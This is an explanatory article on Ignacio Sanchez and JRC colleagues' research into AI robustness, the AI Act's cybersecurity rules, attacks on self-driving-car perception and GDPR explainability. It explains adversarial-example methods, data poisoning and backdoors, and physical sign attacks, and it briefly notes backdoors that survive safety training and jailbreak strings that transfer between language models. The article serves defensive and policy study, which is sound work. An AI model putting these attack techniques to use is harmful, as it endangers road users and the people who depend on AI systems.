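# Ignacio Sanchez on the cybersecurity and robustness of AI under the AI Act

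## Who is Ignacio Sanchez, and what did his 2020 report recommend?

Ignacio Sanchez is a computer engineer who has worked on cybersecurity, privacy and artificial intelligence (AI) at the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's in-house science service, which advises on policy but does not make it. He and a small group of colleagues there have written about how attackers can mislead AI, how far anyone can explain its decisions, and how a company can meet the cybersecurity requirement of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The group published its first long report on the subject in January 2020, more than a year before the Commission proposed that law.

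### Career and publications

Sanchez came to AI from conventional security research. He and his JRC colleague Iwen Coisel spent several years attacking DECT, the radio standard for cordless phones. *Practical Interception of DECT Encrypted Voice Communication in Unified Communications Environments* (Coisel and Sanchez, 2014) deals with eavesdropping on encrypted calls, and *Improved Cryptanalysis of the DECT Standard Cipher* (Coisel and Sanchez, 2015) presents a faster way to recover the encryption key. The journal version, published in 2017 under the same title, reports that the attack needs less than 2.8 minutes of a call whose content the attacker already knows, while the best earlier attack needed more than 11 minutes. It recommends moving phones to a newer cipher.

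Ignacio Sanchez has a doctorate in computer engineering and led several lines of research in the Cyber and Digital Citizen Security Unit of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), according to an undated speaker's biography, CPDP's *Ignacio Sanchez*. In 2023 he was the contact person for the JRC's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act*, in the unit for cybersecurity and digital technologies at Ispra, Italy. The agenda for the June 2026 signing of an agreement between the JRC and CNR, Italy's national research council, lists Igor Nai Fovino as head of that unit, but Sanchez's own post in 2026 is unclear. His full name in JRC records is Jose Ignacio Sanchez Martin, as in the catalogue entry for Hamon, Junklewitz and Sanchez Martin (2020). He is a different person from the subject of Isdefe's *Ignacio Montiel Sánchez*, who leads AI work for the European Defence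 Fund at another Commission department.

His publications on AI, with one broader book on cybersecurity, run as follows:

- 2018: *Artificial Intelligence: A European Perspective*, a JRC report with a J. Sanchez Martin among its many authors.
- January 2020: *Robustness and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence*, by Hamon, Junklewitz and Sanchez.
- 2020: *Cybersecurity, our digital anchor*, by Nai Fovino, Barry and colleagues, with Sanchez as one of the editors.
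- 2021: a joint report with ENISA, the European Union Agency for Cybersecurity, on AI in self-driving cars.
- 2021 and 2022: two papers on explaining automated decisions under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law.
- 2023: the report on the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement, and *Toward explainable, robust and fair AI in automated and autonomous vehicles*, by Kriston, Hamon and colleagues.
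- 2024: *Three Challenges to Secure AI Systems in the Context of AI Regulations*, by Hamon, Junklewitz and colleagues, a journal article.
- June 2025: *Generative AI Outlook Report*, by Abendroth Dias, Arias Cabarcos and colleagues, which has more than seventy authors.

Every item on the list is joint work, which limits what we can conclude about Sanchez's own opinions. The January 2020 report lists its three authors alphabetically, so the order doesn't show who wrote what. His two co-authors, Hamon and Junklewitz, also pursued the same technical line without him in *Putting Adversarial Machine Learning to the Test* (2022), where they argued that research on attacks against AI should use more realistic cases. It is fair to infer that Sanchez was willing to put his name to the arguments, but not that any particular one began with him. The 2020 report also carries a notice that its scientific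 output "does not imply a policy position of the European Commission", so its recommendations are advice to the Commission rather than a statement of what the Commission intended to do.

### Models, systems and the AI Act

The JRC group's work depends on a distinction between an AI model and an AI system. The model is the trained mathematical function that turns an input into an output. The system is the whole product, which combines one or more models with sensors, interfaces, databases, networks and other software. One of the 2020 report's examples is a phone application that identifies butterflies. The model is the function that maps a photograph to a species, while the system also includes the camera, the app and any server it uses. An attacker can attack any of these parts. In this literature, robustness means a model's ability to keep working correctly when inputs are unusual, degraded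 or deliberately manipulated.

The AI Act became law in 2024. The AI Office (2025), the Commission department that helps to enforce it, describes it as a classic EU product safety law that focuses on AI systems and imposes duties that grow with risk. The heaviest duties fall on high-risk AI systems, which the Act defines by their use, such as sorting job applications or scoring people's credit. Providers of these systems must meet requirements on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity before sale or use. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) note in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that legal scholars had paid these provisions little attention.

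The requirements are general, and technical standards supply the detail. European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the Commission's request. Once a harmonised standard is cited in the EU's Official Journal, authorities assume that a company following it has met the matching part of the law, which is called a presumption of conformity. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, a draft on the cybersecurity of AI systems that went out for comment in May 2026, does not yet provide this presumption.

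### How attackers mislead a model

None of this existed when Hamon and colleagues wrote their report. It grew out of the cybersecurity chapter of the 2018 JRC report and covers only machine learning, the branch of AI in which a program extracts patterns from examples instead of following rules written by people. A machine learning model can be unreliable in two ways. It may perform badly in conditions that a person would find normal, or it may perform well but have vulnerabilities that make it fail in special conditions, either by accident or because somebody exploits them.

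As an example of AI's general lack of reliability, Sanchez and his co-authors cite the 2018 crash in Arizona in which an automated test car killed a pedestrian. Before the impact, the software classified her first as a vehicle, then as an unknown static object, then as a bicycle. It placed her in the car's path only 1.2 seconds before the impact. The designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Nobody attacked that car, but the authors worry that an adversary can provoke such errors on purpose. They sort the weaknesses specific to machine learning into three classes.

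Data poisoning means tampering with the data a model learns from. The attacker may want to ruin the model, lower its performance, or plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that produces the behaviour the attacker wants. Models that keep retraining on fresh data can be poisoned slowly, by examples that each look harmless but together shift the boundary between, say, "fraud" and "not fraud". Systems that learn from rewards fail in a similar way if someone corrupts the reward signal. Because large models are expensive to train, many developers start from a model that a third party has already trained, which may already contain a backdoor. This last route has become more important, and Abendroth Dias and colleagues describe it as a particular danger of models whose parameters anyone can download. They cite experiments in which backdoors survived both further training and safety training.

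Adversarial examples are inputs that an attacker has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a finished model gets them wrong. Write $f$ for the model, $x$ for an image and $y$ for its correct label. The attacker wants a change $\delta$, with no pixel moving by more than a small amount $r$, such that $f(x+\delta) \neq y$. The 2020 report illustrates this with the Basic Iterative Method, which repeats one step:

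$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}\big(x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(f(x_t), y))\big)$$

$L$ measures the model's error. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ shows which direction of change in each pixel would increase that error. The method moves each pixel by a tiny step $\alpha$ in that direction, and "clip" keeps the result within $r$ of the original. In the report's illustration, a standard image classifier recognises a school bus in the original photograph but assigns a wrong label with high confidence after the attack, even though people see almost no difference between the two images.

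Model flaws, the third class, are weaknesses in the mathematics of learning, such as an architecture that reacts badly to noise. This is the least clear of the three classes. Hamon and colleagues define it in two sentences, and most of the rest of the section is about adversarial examples that still work in the physical world when the viewpoint and brightness change. The term also appears in the later AI Act, which Digital Policy Alert summarises as requiring high-risk systems to withstand threats including manipulated datasets, deceptive inputs and "model flaws".

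The formula above needs the model's internal parameters, but Hamon and colleagues give three reasons why keeping them secret is unlikely to stop an attacker. First, an attacker can send the model a limited series of well-chosen inputs, record the answers, and train a substitute model to imitate them. The attacker can then compute gradients on the substitute. Second, adversarial examples made for one model often work on another, a property called transferability, so even a rough substitute may be enough. Third, an ordinary break-in to the server that stores the model would expose the entire model.

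Later evidence supports the claim that attacks transfer between models. Abendroth Dias and colleagues report that strings of text which break the safety training of openly available language models often work on closed commercial ones too. But the 2020 report claimed transferability only "in many configurations", and secrecy still makes attacks harder. It is also unclear whether real criminals use these methods. The 2025 outlook cites a paper by Apruzzese and colleagues called "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients", and Hamon and Junklewitz themselves wanted a clearer connection between laboratory attacks and actual cybersecurity practice. The 2020 report is convincing on what an attacker could do but contains little on how often such attacks happen.

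### Five defences

Developers can defend against poisoning by sanitising the data, which means removing malicious examples before training starts. Either hand-written rules or a second AI model can do the filtering. Hamon and colleagues concede that human intervention may be inevitable in very important cases. This has become harder, because today's largest models learn from more text and images, collected across the internet, than any team of people could review.

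Robust training changes how a model learns. Developers generate adversarial examples and add them to the training data with the correct labels, so the model learns to resist them. They may also use statistical techniques that make the model less sensitive to small changes. The authors expect some loss of ordinary performance. They also don't expect a permanent solution, and their example is distillation, which acts on a model's outputs to make it less sensitive. Researchers proposed it, others broke it, and a repaired version followed. Training a model against known attacks doesn't guarantee that it will resist new ones.

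Extensive testing means trying the model on more than the dataset it came with. One benchmark, ImageNet-C, adds snow, fog, motion blur or sensor noise to ordinary photographs. The report borrows two ideas from medical research. The first is external validation, which uses data from another time and another place, and the second is a warning about spectrum bias, where a test set consists mostly of easy cases. Any performance measure only approximates the real task, so developers who optimise for the measure may end up with a model that scores well but does the job badly. Tests can reveal failures but cannot establish that none remain, especially when someone is searching for one.

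Formal verification tries to prove that a model behaves correctly. Nobody can prove that a malware detector never labels a malicious file as harmless, because there is no list of all possible malicious files and no formal definition of one. Researchers instead try to prove that every input within a small distance of a known example gets the same answer as that example. Standard algorithms could check this quickly for a linear model, which only adds and multiplies by constants. Neural networks are highly non-linear, so the methods approximate the non-linear operations or track a whole region of inputs through the network layer by layer. In 2020 these methods did not scale to large networks. Even a complete proof of this kind would not cover inputs far from the known examples.

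Differential privacy protects something else, the confidentiality of the training data. Models can memorise what they learn from, and the report mentions an attack that extracted credit card numbers from a text autocompletion model. The remedy is to add noise during training, so that no single record has much influence on the result. In its basic form the guarantee is that for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record, and any set $S$ of possible trained models,

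$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \leq e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S]$$

where $M$ is the training procedure and a smaller $\varepsilon$ means more privacy. More privacy requires more noise, and too much of it can greatly reduce accuracy. The authors treat the technique as an addition to other measures, such as limiting how many queries an outsider may send.

### Certification and the human default

No combination of these defences gives a guarantee, and Hamon and colleagues took this as the starting point for their certification proposal. The EU already had a certification framework for digital products under its Cybersecurity Act, and they suggested extending it to AI, based on a risk assessment and extensive testing. The risk assessment would cover the system's effects on its surroundings, its likely attackers and its known vulnerabilities. The testing would include edge cases and data from outside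 the training set. The acceptable risk of failure would depend on the system's autonomy and the consequences of a failure.

They then asked whether the certificate of a model that keeps learning should expire, since such a model, unlike a bridge or a toaster, may behave quite differently after a few updates. They left the question open. Their premise is too general, since many models stay fixed between releases, but even a fixed model's certificate loses value as new attacks appear. Under the later AI Act, certificates from outside assessors lapse after at most four or five years, depending on the type of system. A substantial modification also requires a new assessment, unless the provider planned and documented the change in advance.

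For critical uses without a safe and secure technical solution, the report recommended that human supervision and final decision-making "remain the default option". This is sensible where the person has time and information, but it can fail, as in the report's own example of the car in Arizona, whose human operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact. The report also requires the reviewer to understand the processing well enough to assess it, which would help in slower settings such as lending or welfare, and it warns against blind trust in systems that perform well most of the time. Neither point solves the problem for machines that act faster than people can.

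### The four recommendations

The report closes with four recommendations, and each has a later counterpart.

1. An impact assessment for AI, on the model of the one that the GDPR requires for risky uses of personal data. The authors wanted it for any automated system that might harm people's rights or interests, including machines that move through public space by computer vision. The AI Act's fundamental rights impact assessment is similar but narrower. It applies to certain high-risk systems, and mainly to public bodies, private providers of public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance.
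2. Standardised methods to assess robustness, which would establish the conditions in which a given model can be relied on. Article 15(2) of the AI Act, one of the provisions that Nolte and colleagues examine, tells the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods. A related duty concerns the most advanced models: the European Commission's *New EU plan to address the risks and opportunities of advanced AI* (2026) describes evaluation and risk assessment before they enter the EU market.
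3. Published good practice on known vulnerabilities. Machine learning engineers mostly come from statistics and mathematics, the authors observed, and often do not know standard security procedures. They proposed a catalogue like ATT&CK, a public list of hackers' techniques from the American non-profit MITRE. MITRE now runs ATLAS, a catalogue of just this kind for attacks on AI, and the US standards institute NIST published its own taxonomy in 2025.
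4. Transparency, with explainability-by-design for systems that may harm fundamental rights. Article 13 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output.

Common sources explain the report's resemblance to later EU rules at least as well as its influence does. GDPR assessments and ATT&CK already existed, and the Commission's expert group on AI had listed technical robustness and transparency among its requirements in 2019. CECE, the trade association for construction equipment makers, did present the report at the time as a preview of EU rules, in *European Commission’s technical report hints on the future regulatory framework of AI*.

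One passage in the 2020 report has aged badly. Hamon and colleagues wrote that AI researchers agreed human-level intelligence was unlikely in the coming decades, but cited no survey for it. They also expected that AI would not replace human operators in the foreseeable future. The Commission's action plan on cybersecurity and AI of July 2026, in the version from the Council of the EU, cites a measurement showing that the length of cyber tasks AI can complete alone was doubling over a matter of months. That fits poorly with the report's picture of tools that merely free people for complex work, though it does not refute a prediction about decades, because task length in one field is different from human-level intelligence. The report's security argument does not depend on the forecasts. Hamon and colleagues held that AI could do harm wherever people gave it autonomy without safeguards to monitor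 it, whatever the model's design, and more capable systems make that concern more pressing.

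## How could an attacker mislead the AI in a self-driving car?

A year after their 2020 report, Hamon, Junklewitz and Sanchez applied its ideas to a single product, working with three authors from ENISA. *Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Driving* (Dede, Naydenov and colleagues), which ENISA published on 11 February 2021, examines the AI in cars that can drive without a human, either on certain roads or everywhere. It covers the weaknesses that AI adds to those of any computerised car. Carmakers reveal little about their software, so the team relied mainly on academic research and acknowledged that the known attacks on AI in cars came from laboratories and controlled tests.

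### From the camera to the brakes

A self-driving car processes information in sequence. Sensors collect data, perception software identifies what is around the car, planning software selects an action, and control software carries it out by steering, accelerating or braking.

Each sensor has weaknesses that another can partly offset. Cameras capture colour, which the car needs for signs and traffic lights, but they work poorly in fog, rain and sudden changes of light. Lidar, which measures distance with lasers, reaches up to 200 metres, about twice as far as a camera, but doesn't capture colour. Radar works in bad weather but gives a coarse picture. Software usually merges the data from all three. This helps less with road signs, because lidar and radar can detect an object beside the road but not its colours.

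Dede and colleagues concentrate on images because in 2021 self-driving cars used machine learning mostly for perception. Neural networks found the pedestrians, vehicles, signs and lanes in the images. Route finding needed no learning, because it is a search for the best path through a map. Learned models for choosing manoeuvres were still research, and control relied on conventional feedback, which compares the desired speed with the measured speed and corrects the difference. The division is less clear today, since some carmakers, including Tesla, have moved towards a single network that turns camera images into driving commands, a design the 2021 report described as a research trend.

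A perception error is dangerous because the later steps in the chain depend on perception. If the perception system mistakes a "keep right" sign for a "priority road" sign, the planner can work as designed and still choose the wrong manoeuvre.

### Why a tiny change can be enough

The 2020 report had already set out the iterative method for making adversarial examples. A much simpler model shows why such small changes work. Suppose the model calculates a score from an image by multiplying the brightness $x_i$ of each pixel, from 0 to 1, by a weight $w_i$ and adding everything up:

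$$s(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i x_i + b$$

Here $b$ is a constant. If the score is above zero, the model labels the image "stop sign". An attacker wants to push the score below zero but may change each pixel by at most $\varepsilon$. The best strategy is to darken every pixel with a positive weight and brighten every pixel with a negative weight, so that all the changes push the same way. The score then moves by

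$$|\Delta s| = \varepsilon \sum_{i=1}^{n} |w_i| = \varepsilon \times n \times \overline{|w|}$$

where $\overline{|w|}$ is the average size of a weight. With 10,000 pixels, an average weight of 0.01 and a change of 0.01 per pixel, the score moves by 0.01 × 10,000 × 0.01 = 1.0. An image that scored 0.6 now scores −0.4, and the stop sign is gone, although no pixel has changed by more than one per cent of the range from black to white.

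Random noise of the same strength has almost no effect. If all the weights have a size of 0.01 and each pixel goes up or down by 0.01 at random, most of the effects cancel out and the score typically moves by about 0.01. The deliberate attack moves the score a hundred times as far, and this advantage grows with the square root of the number of pixels. A model can therefore work well on grainy pictures and still fail against an attacker, so passing a test with random noise is weak evidence of security.

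A neural network isn't linear, but for small enough changes it behaves roughly as if it were. If $L$ is the model's error and $\delta_i$ the change to pixel $i$, then

$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \delta_i \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}$$

The gradient now replaces the weights, so under this approximation, one step of the 2020 report's method, enlarged to $\varepsilon$, raises the error as much as possible. Dede and colleagues call this one-step attack the Fast Gradient Sign Method. The approximation becomes less accurate further from the original image, so the iterative method takes many smaller steps instead.

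A change can also be small in area. A sticker changes few pixels but may change them a lot. In the toy model, changing 100 pixels by the full range of 1 each would also shift the score by 1.0. People can see the sticker but may mistake it for graffiti.

### From pixels to the street

All this assumes that the attacker can set the pixel values directly. On a road, the attacker can only alter an object, such as a sign, and the car's camera produces the pixels. The sign's angle and size in the image change as the car approaches. The light varies, motion blurs the image, and the camera's software filters and resizes it. If a finely tuned pattern shifts by even a few pixels, it may no longer line up with the weights, and its effect can shrink towards that of random noise.

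Attackers can plan for this. One technique in the 2021 report searches for a change that works on average over many random transformations $t$, such as rotations and changes of brightness:

$$\max_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{t}\big[L(f(t(x+\delta)),\, y)\big]$$

where $f$ is the model and $y$ the correct label. The resulting pattern is more likely to survive the trip through a real camera.

Several of the demonstrations on real cars were cruder than the mathematical attacks. In one, researchers used black tape to lengthen the middle bar of the "3" on a 35 mph sign, and a Tesla read it as 85 mph. In another, a drone projected a false road sign, which a Mobileye driver-assistance system accepted as real. Kriston and colleagues include a later talk by Yuval Elovici and Asaf Shabtai of Ben-Gurion University, whose team hid a road sign in an advertisement on a digital billboard. The sign appeared for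 a split second, and a Tesla on Autopilot stopped in the middle of the road. An attacker can project a sign or pedestrian without calculating gradients, so training a model to resist tiny pixel changes would not necessarily help. The Ben-Gurion team's defence used four small networks to check an object's light, context, surface and depth.

Dede and colleagues also ran their own experiment. They trained YOLOv5, a widely used object detector, on a public set of German traffic scenes and attacked it in two ways. The first attack made slight changes across a whole image that contained two signs, and the detector found more than 100. So many false detections could slow the system down or cause the car to ignore the real signs. The second attack changed only a small patch on one sign, as a sticker would, and the detector classified the "keep right" sign as "priority road".

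The experiment illustrates the attacks but doesn't measure how dangerous they are. It shows one scene for each attack and gives no success rate, so we can't tell how many scenes it would take to find one where the attack works. The sticker was simulated in the image file instead of being printed and driven past, which leaves out the difficulties of angle, light and blur. The overflow attack requires malicious software to be running on the car's computer already, and an attacker with that much access may have easier ways to cause harm.

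### The worst scenarios mostly start elsewhere

The same report rates five hypothetical attacks by their impact and by how far the damage could spread from one car to others:

| Scenario | Way in | Impact | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered road signs or lane markings | The street | Medium to high | Low |
| Tampering with the data that the planning software receives | A flaw in the car's internet-connected console, or access during maintenance | High | High |
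| Poisoned training data about stop signs | Unusual cases that cars send back to the manufacturer | High | Medium |
| Rogue firmware | The manufacturer's update servers | High to crucial | High |
| Jammed sensors or false satellite positioning | Radio signals | High to crucial | High |

The altered sign, which gets most of the attention in research on adversarial examples, has the lowest rating in both columns. It affects only the cars that pass it, and a road crew can fix it within hours. A rogue update could reach a whole fleet at once. The attacker might change the image recognition model so that it no longer detects pedestrians, but would get in through a software flaw, a misconfigured server or a stolen administrator account. Dede and colleagues list sixteen countermeasures for this scenario, all of them conventional security measures, such as secure start-up, audit logs and strong authentication.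 In a 2015 precedent for the console route, two researchers took remote control of a Jeep through its entertainment system without attacking any AI, and the manufacturer recalled 1.4 million vehicles.

These ratings are the authors' judgement. The authors don't explain how they reached them or estimate how likely each attack is. The spread rating for jamming also looks too high, since a radio transmitter affects the vehicles within its range, not a fleet across several countries. But exact ratings aren't needed for the broader point that a carmaker could make its perception model very robust and still lose control of it through an ordinary break-in.

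### What the authors recommended

Their recommendations fall into five groups. Carmakers should test models and data throughout a car's life, because each update can introduce a new weakness, and keep records that allow investigators to reconstruct a decision after a crash. They should extend security policy to suppliers, since a car may contain dozens of electronic control units from several manufacturers, as well as pre-trained models of uncertain origin. They should combine AI security with ordinary cybersecurity. They should prepare for incidents through mandatory reporting standards and drills that involve senior management. Finally, they should pool skills by putting experts in cars, machine learning and security in the same teams.

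In the third group, Dede and colleagues observe that AI has no equivalent of the "prepared statement", a ready-made protection against SQL injection. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into, say, a login form. A prepared statement fixes the command in advance, so the database treats whatever the user types as data and never as an instruction. An AI model that reads camera images has to let the pixels determine its output, and the attacker's changes arrive in those same pixels, so a programmer can't block them separately. Dede and colleagues suggest several partial protections instead, including tamper-resistant sensors, authenticated components, training on adversarial examples and limits on how much a model can change after deployment.

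Most of the 2020 report's recommendations are about organisation, and few are specific enough for an inspector to check. One questionable recommendation is that the industry use standardised components and "homogeneous AI solutions". Shared components are easier to test and repair, but if many brands use the same model, an attack on one is likely to work on all of them. The report itself discusses how attacks transfer between models, which is a reason for caution.

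### Do the attacks work on commercial cars?

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested three published attacks, which use stickers to hide a sign from the detector, on four recent car models from leading brands in the United States. They designed the stickers on two publicly available detectors, without any knowledge of the cars' software, and then drove the cars towards stop signs and 25 mph signs. Of 30 combinations of attack, detector, sign and car, 28 had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers when they transferred their attacks to other AI models.

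The two combinations that worked both hid the stop sign from the same car in all three runs, a higher success rate than in the original papers. A low average therefore doesn't mean that every car is safe, and an attacker who knows which model is vulnerable can succeed much more often than 6.67% of the time.

Wang and colleagues suggest that one reason for the failures is that three of the four cars kept a detected sign in memory until they passed it, even when the sign was visible for only one second and a minute then went by. Suppose the system has ten independent chances to detect a sign and the attack defeats each one with probability 0.9. The sign stays hidden only if the attack succeeds all ten times, which has a probability of $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%. An attacker who wants the car to detect a sign that isn't there needs only one success in ten, which is almost certain at the same rate.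 Some attacks with reported success rates of roughly 50% to 90% scored 6.6% or less on the researchers' own, more detailed measure.

But memory doesn't explain the road results very well. The stickers worked against only one car, which had this memory, and the one car without it resisted every attack. Differences between the public detectors and the cars' own models probably matter too. The tests were also limited to cars driving at 5 mph in a rooftop car park on sunny afternoons. These cars had driver-assistance systems, which are simpler than the self-driving systems in the 2021 report.

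On balance, this evidence supports the low rating for altered signs and weakens the impression left by the YOLOv5 experiment. It doesn't cover that experiment's second attack, which replaced one sign with another instead of hiding it.

### Vehicle testing and the law

Kriston and colleagues, including Sanchez, looked at the regulators' side in a 2023 report summarising a March 2022 JRC workshop with fourteen talks. They found that nobody was assessing adversarial attacks on sensors at the level of the whole vehicle. Official tests treated the car as a black box and ran it through a limited set of scenarios. Patrick Seiniger of Germany's highway research institute described an alternative in which inspectors vary the tests partly at random, so that manufacturers can't build a car just to pass. This would also help with security, since an attacker looks for cases that the official tests leave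 out. Kriston and colleagues also wanted a matrix showing how ready the tests for each type of attack and natural disturbance were for use in certification.

The workshop led to *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (Fernández Llorca, Hamon and colleagues, 2024), which covers cybersecurity, transparency, robustness and fairness. Sanchez is one of its twelve authors, and six of the others had spoken at the workshop. In the 2025 journal version, Fernández Llorca and colleagues still describe significant challenges and call for expertise from several disciplines.

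Two sets of rules each cover part of the problem. One, UN Regulation 155, deals with the cybersecurity of vehicles. Before authorities approve a new type of vehicle, its manufacturer must show that it has a system for managing cyber risks, including those from suppliers, over a vehicle's whole life. The EU has applied the regulation to new types since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024. The regulation suits the rogue update and the hacked console well but the altered sign less well, because it defines cybersecurity as protection against threats to electrical or electronic components, and a sticker on a sign touches none of the car's components. Dede and colleagues, who had seen the draft regulation, already thought such rules should take account of AI's specific features.

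The AI Act's robustness and cybersecurity requirements don't apply directly to AI in cars. Article 2(2) of the Act, as adopted in 2024, exempts AI in products with their own EU approval regimes, such as cars, from most of the Act's provisions. Instead, the Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes new rules under the vehicle laws. The cybersecurity requirement that Sanchez and his co-authors analysed in 2023 therefore reaches cars only through later vehicle legislation.

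### A platform for a different task

ENISA and the JRC are due to work together again under the European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in July. By the end of 2026, they are to build a secure platform for testing how well advanced AI performs cybersecurity work, such as finding software flaws and responding to incidents. Participants would bring their own access to AI models and pay their own costs. They would be able to test the models on simulated networks without risk to real infrastructure. In *Commission presents EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the European Commission says it expects transport to be one of the sectors that benefit.

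The 2021 report was about protecting AI from attackers, whereas the platform is for testing AI as a tool for defenders. According to the plan, the platform is not meant to check general-purpose models for compliance with the AI Act. The JRC could upgrade a platform it already runs, but the description does not connect the project to Sanchez. A transport company might use the platform to find out whether an AI model can spot the flaws in an update server, where one of the worst scenarios in the 2021 report begins, but it would not learn whether its vehicles can read a stop sign with a sticker on it.

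## Can people get a usable explanation of an automated decision?

The 2020 report covers explanation as well as attacks. When a bank's software refuses a loan, the applicant may see only the decision. In *Explainable AI as a Component of Building Trust*, Langenbucher says someone with a disappointing credit score would want to know more either to change their behaviour or to prepare a lawsuit. Changing behaviour requires advice that works, while a lawsuit requires a true account that a court can check, so an explanation may serve one purpose and be useless for the other.

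### The rights in the GDPR

Hamon and colleagues found the relevant rights in several parts of the GDPR. Under Articles 13 and 14, an organisation that makes automated decisions about people must tell them so and give them meaningful information about the logic involved and the likely consequences. Article 15 lets people request the same information later. Article 22 gives them a right not to be subject to a fully automated decision that has legal or similarly serious effects, unless the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on their explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still ask for a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the decision.

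Only Recital 71, in the GDPR's preamble, mentions an explanation of the decision itself. Recitals guide the interpretation of EU law but create no duties on their own, so lawyers disagreed about whether a right to an explanation existed. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, wrote that the GDPR contained no such legally binding right. In the same year, Gianclaudio Malgieri and Giovanni Comandé argued that it did contain a right to "legibility".

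Hamon and colleagues took no side in this dispute and asked what the technology could do. They thought explanations mattered whichever side was right, because people can't contest a decision they don't understand.

### From open code to an explanation

The 2020 report distinguishes three levels of transparency. At the level of implementation, outsiders know which operations the model performs and with which parameters. At the level of specification, they also know its task, its training data and how its developers trained it, so they could rebuild it from scratch. At the level of interpretability, people understand why the model produces its outputs. AI systems in 2020 generally didn't reach this third level. A company could publish every parameter of a neural network without reaching it.

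An interpretable output may still not explain a decision to the person who receives it. In one of the report's examples, a method highlights the animal's head as the part of a photograph that led a model to answer "squirrel". An engineer can use this to check that the model relied on the relevant part of the image. But a patient who sees a similar highlight on an X-ray still doesn't know why that patch suggests a disease. Hamon and colleagues therefore wanted different explanations for users, engineers and certification bodies.

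A counterfactual explanation is easier for a layperson to use. It describes what would have had to be different for the decision to change. If $x$ stands for the facts about a person and $f$ for the model, the method looks for the nearest alternative $x'$ with the desired result:

$$\min_{x'}\ d(x, x') \quad \text{such that} \quad f(x') = \text{yes}$$

Here $d$ measures how far the alternative is from the real facts. In the 2020 report, a university's software refuses a scholarship to a student with an average of 12.6 and states that an average above 14 would have been enough. The gap is just over 1.4 points.

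Suppose the average covers ten equally weighted subjects, each marked out of 20. The student has a total of 126 points and needs more than 140. If the university recorded one mark as 2 when it was 17, the correction would bring the total to 141, and the student would have good grounds to contest the refusal. The student can also use the explanation to set a target for next year. But it doesn't justify the threshold of 14, and it wouldn't help a student who thinks grades are the wrong basis for a scholarship.

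### Should the model be readable from the start?

Developers can build a model that people can read directly, such as a short list of rules or a weighted sum, or they can use a complex model and explain its output with a separate method, which is called a post-hoc explanation. Many post-hoc methods train a simpler model to imitate the original, much as an attacker does when building a substitute model.

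The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin objected to post-hoc explanations for high-stakes decisions in a 2019 paper that the 2020 report cites. She argued that if the simpler model always matched the original, nobody would need the original. The simpler model must therefore be wrong in some cases, and the person affected can't tell whether their case is one of them. Rudin also denied that readable models must be less accurate, especially when the data consist of meaningful facts such as income or past payments.

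Hamon and colleagues agreed that simple models with well-chosen inputs can sometimes compete with complex ones, but thought that making complex models more interpretable would almost inevitably reduce their performance somewhat. Rudin has the better argument on credit scoring, where the inputs are already meaningful, but her argument is harder to make for X-rays, because a single pixel means nothing by itself.

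Post-hoc explanations have a further problem when the two sides have opposing interests, as a bank and a rejected applicant do. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, concluded that such explanations can't achieve the transparency that the law seeks. A small example shows how much freedom the bank has. Its score adds two points for every €1,000 of monthly income and subtracts one point for every €1,000 of debt. An applicant earns €2,000 and owes €6,000. SHAP, a popular post-hoc method, works out how much each fact moves the score compared with an average:

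| Comparison group | Average income | Average debt | Effect of income | Effect of debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | €3,000 | €5,000 | −2 | −1 |
| Approved applicants | €3,500 | €2,000 | −3 | −4 |

The bank can name either low income or high debt as the main reason, and both calculations are correct. The applicant could notice this choice by reading the weights in a formula this short, but with a neural network they would see only the explanation the bank picked.

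A company could also lie. AlgorithmWatch's *“Explainable AI” doesn’t work for online services* describes an analogy from the researchers Le Merrer and Trédan. A bouncer turns someone away and blames her white shoes. If another person in white shoes then gets in, that exposes the lie. But when software uses hundreds of variables, finding such a pair is close to impossible. The researchers wanted inspectors to do at least part of the checking on the company's premises.

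Hamon and colleagues at the JRC warned in 2020 that post-hoc explanation methods are statistical and make errors, so people should examine their results carefully. This advice addresses honest mistakes, but not a company that chooses the most convenient explanation. Tech Policy Press's *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decisionmaking in Europe's GDPR* goes further, concluding that a right to explanation is feasible only with interpretable models.

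### Explanation as a security check

The JRC group also used explanations to find out whether a model relies on a spurious pattern. Suppose most X-rays of infected patients in a training set come from one portable machine, which prints a small letter in the corner. A model could learn to rely on the letter. It would score well on further images from the same hospital and fail elsewhere, and anyone who could add or remove the letter could control the diagnosis. An explanation that highlighted the corner would show an engineer the problem, though it would mean little to a patient.

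But the 2020 report claims too much when it adds that a sound explanation guarantees the model has found causal relations. An explanation can at best show which patterns the model uses. People need medical knowledge or an experiment to establish that a pattern has anything to do with the disease.

### An X-ray and a loan

Sanchez and his co-authors then tested the GDPR's demands on concrete cases. Hamon, Junklewitz and Sanchez wrote *Impossible Explanations?* (2021) with their JRC colleague Laurent Beslay and two legal scholars, Malgieri and Paul de Hert. The same team, without Beslay, wrote *Bridging the gap between AI and explainability in the GDPR* (2022).

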